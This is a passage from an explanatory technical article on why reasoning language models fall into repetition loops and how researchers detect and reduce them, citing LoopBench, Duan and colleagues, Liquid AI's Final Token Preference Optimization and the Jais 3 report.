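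Numerical loops may have a different cause because the correct text can repeat. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the digits 142857, so a model that keeps writing them is right until it reaches the requested length, and it has to keep count to stop there. LoopBench limits the requested length to 500 digits so that a valid calculation can't go on indefinitely.

Duan and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 15.4 per cent of outputs, about half the rate of the ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size. Distillation therefore doesn't always increase looping. But Pipis and colleagues made a different comparison, between distilled models and their teachers.

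The choice of test also strongly affects the measured rate of looping. On AIME 2025, Duan and colleagues found that the distilled 7B model looped in 6.7 per cent of cases, equivalent to 2 of the 30 problems. Pipis and colleagues found a rate of 49 per cent across two years of the contest, but they used greedy decoding and a different loop detector.

Two leading closed models from 2025 looped much less on LoopBench. With reasoning switched on, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looped in 5.3 per cent of outputs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 4.7 per cent, nearly always by repeating digits. Neither looped on AIME 2025. Both companies have since released newer models, which may loop at different rates.

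### How circular reasoning begins

Duan and colleagues found that in a statement loop, the ideas usually start to repeat before the words do. They averaged the model's internal activity over each sentence and used these averages to sort the sentences into 200 groups. Before the first exact repetition, the text was already cycling through the same few groups with new wording each time. They call this circular reasoning because what the model has just written serves as a reason to write it again.

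The cycle often followed an impasse, where the model neither solved the problem nor ended its attempt. Words such as "But" and "Wait" then became more frequent, and the model attended more to their earlier occurrences. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping outputs with 50 others and found that both measures peaked just before the loop. They conclude that this attention drives statement loops, but they didn't test whether changing the attention would stop the loops. A model that keeps failing to solve a problem would write "Wait" often whether or not this attention causes loops.

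Once exact repetition starts, the model's usual pattern of attention helps to maintain it. The models studied attend mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, and in a loop the recent ones are all copies of earlier text.

Duan and colleagues used the early signs to predict loops. They trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score *x* for how much the model's activity resembled a loop, then added up the excess over a normal level *r*:

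*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *r*)

A single unusual sentence has little effect on *S*, but a long series pushes it over an alarm threshold. The alarm must also persist for several sentences. In tests on eight models, this method detected between 64 and 76 per cent of statement loops before they began, typically more than 1,300 tokens ahead.

It also gave a false alarm for 24 to 34 per cent of normal outputs. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were going to loop, then at the rates for the distilled 14B model, the method would catch 38 of them and raise 266 false alarms. It could be useful for prompting the model to try another approach, but not for cutting off its answer.

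### Making sure or failing to progress

A model that rechecks the same sum until its budget runs out resembles Bostrom's endlessly checking machine. The closest match is at the end of the second AIME trace, where OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the sets of three digits that add up to 17. It had found all three sets, but kept testing the same combinations instead of counting them.

Most of the evidence suggests that models loop because they fail to make progress, rather than to check their answers. Nearly all the tested models looped more on problems they couldn't solve, whereas looping to check should be most common when a model has an answer. Phi-4-reasoning did loop after finding answers, but it repeated announcements about formatting, which didn't check those answers. Restating that a two-letter word is in alphabetical order also doesn't make a correct answer more likely.

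The maze models are the clearest case. They were trained only to predict the teacher's next step, with no reward for reaching the goal, and still went back to the start indefinitely. Behaviour that looks like excessive caution therefore doesn't require the model to have a goal.

Repetitive text in the context can also make a model loop on a problem it is able to solve. When Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the student's trace at the point of the algebra mistake, it corrected the mistake in every greedy continuation and eventually reached the right answer. When they gave it the later part, after the student had been repeating itself for some time, all its greedy continuations repeated the student's loop. At a temperature of 0.7, 34 of its 50 samples made progress, compared with 10 of the student's.

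This evidence doesn't rule out that a reasoning model can learn a habit of checking its work. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it would encourage checking wherever checking helps. The traces come from a small distilled model, and the only comparison before and after reinforcement learning was on Phi-4, where the training was light.

### Changing the token that starts a loop

Each repetition makes the next more likely, so it may be best to intervene at the first one. In July 2026, Liquid AI, which makes the LFM family of small models, described its training method, Antidoom, in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. The company uses "doom loop" to mean repetition that continues until the model reaches its length limit.

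The method first has the model answer difficult prompts at low temperature and collects the loops. It looks for a passage that occurs at least four times in a row over at least 60 characters, then finds the token that began the first repetition. That token becomes the rejected choice, and up to 20 other tokens that were plausible under the model's predictions at that point become the preferred choices.

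In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" started more loops than any other token, at 11.4 per cent. "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together started another 12.8 per cent, so words of doubt started only a minority of loops in this model. The method also limits how often any one token appears in the training data, because suppressing "Wait" or "So" everywhere would harm reasoning.

Direct preference optimisation, which Cardoso and colleagues used on document transcription, compares whole outputs. Final Token Preference Optimization changes only the choice of the next token. The Jais team gives a precise form of it in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six models built mainly for Arabic. If Δ is the score of a preferred token minus the score of the rejected one, the penalty for that pair is

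penalty = *w* × log(1 + e^(2 − Δ)), where *w* = (2 − Δ)/2, kept between 0 and 1

The penalty is 3.05 when the rejected token leads by 1 point, 0.66 when the preferred token leads by 1 point, and zero when the preferred token leads by 2 points or more. A second term penalises changes to the scores of all the other tokens, to keep the model otherwise unchanged. Training stops once about 35 per cent of the preferred tokens rank above the rejected ones.

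Liquid AI reports that its own method reduced the share of LFM2.5-2.6B's responses that looped from 10.2 to 1.4 per cent on a set of reasoning prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, the share fell from 22.9 to 1 per cent under greedy decoding. Scores on other tests also rose, which the company attributes entirely to answers that loops had previously prevented.

The training also made the advice to raise the temperature unsuitable for LFM2.5-2.6B. The model scored better at higher temperatures before the training, but afterwards it did best with almost no randomness and got worse near a temperature of 1. Randomness seems to have helped this model mainly by preventing loops, while somewhat reducing its accuracy.

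The fix has to use little training, because longer training often created new loops. Even after a successful round, other tokens could still start loops elsewhere, so Liquid AI sometimes repeats the whole process.

### Six model sizes compared

The Jais team applied the same method to all six of its models and measured loops after every stage of training. Each model answered 3,061 prompts at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with up to 22,000 tokens per answer. The stages in the table are further training on Arabic and English text, fine-tuning on example answers, the loop training, and reinforcement learning.

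| Parameters | After text training | After fine-tuning | After loop training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion, about 4 billion active | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion, about 23 billion active | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

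Fine-tuning on example answers made loops more common in all six models, which is further evidence that imitating good answers isn't enough to prevent them. After fine-tuning, larger models looped less often, except for the 36-billion-parameter model, which uses only about 4 billion parameters for each token. This supports Pipis and colleagues on model size, and the comparison is fairly direct because the models had nearly the same training data.

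The loop training worked on models of every size tested, including one about a hundred times as large as those in Liquid AI's tests. It also reduced the effect of temperature. Before the training, the 7-billion-parameter model looped in 18.8 per cent of answers at a temperature of 0.1 and 7.7 per cent at 0.6. Afterwards, the rate stayed between 1.1 and 1.9 per cent at all three temperatures tested.

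*Jais 3* uses the same detector to find loops for training and to count them afterwards, though on different prompts. The detector finds only exact repetition in cycles of up to 1,024 characters, so it would miss the circular reasoning that Duan and colleagues describe, in which each round has new wording. The results also don't include the share of answers that reached the token limit, so a model that stopped repeating itself but never finished would count as a success.

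### Rewards that depend on length

Reinforcement learning can penalise unfinished chains of thought directly. For each training prompt, the Jais models generated 16 responses of up to 16,384 tokens. On mathematics problems, a response earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong or unfinished. Training compared each response's reward with the average for the 16 responses to that prompt.

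If 12 of the 16 responses are correct and the other 4 run to the limit, the average reward is 0.75. Training then makes each correct response more likely, with a weight of 0.25, and each unfinished one less likely, with a weight of −0.75. If all 16 run to the limit, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The method also divides each response's weight by its length, so a token in an unfinished response of 16,384 tokens gets about one-sixteenth of the correction it would get in a failed response of 1,000 tokens. *Jais 3* cites a finding that this division favours longer responses when the reward is below average, which works against the aim of stopping sooner.

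For prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, the reward starts from the share of instructions it followed. It then loses up to 0.4 for repetition, 0.3 for being too short and 0.1 for being too long. If there is no specific length requirement, the penalty for a long answer begins at 1,200 words and grows with the square of the excess. An answer of 1,800 words loses 0.025, and one of 2,400 words loses the full 0.1. The penalty for short answers applies only to those that follow at least 80 per cent of the instructions.

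These penalties apply only to the final answer, not the chain of thought. An answer that degenerates into repetition can score at most −0.5, and one that reaches the token limit at most −0.25. But if the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the answer is empty and the reward is 0. A loop in the chain of thought therefore scores higher than a loop in the answer, though both normally score below a finished response.

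The average rate of loops fell from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent during this stage. The Jais team didn't train a comparison model without the penalties, so the drop could also come from the rewards for correct answers, which a looping response never earns.
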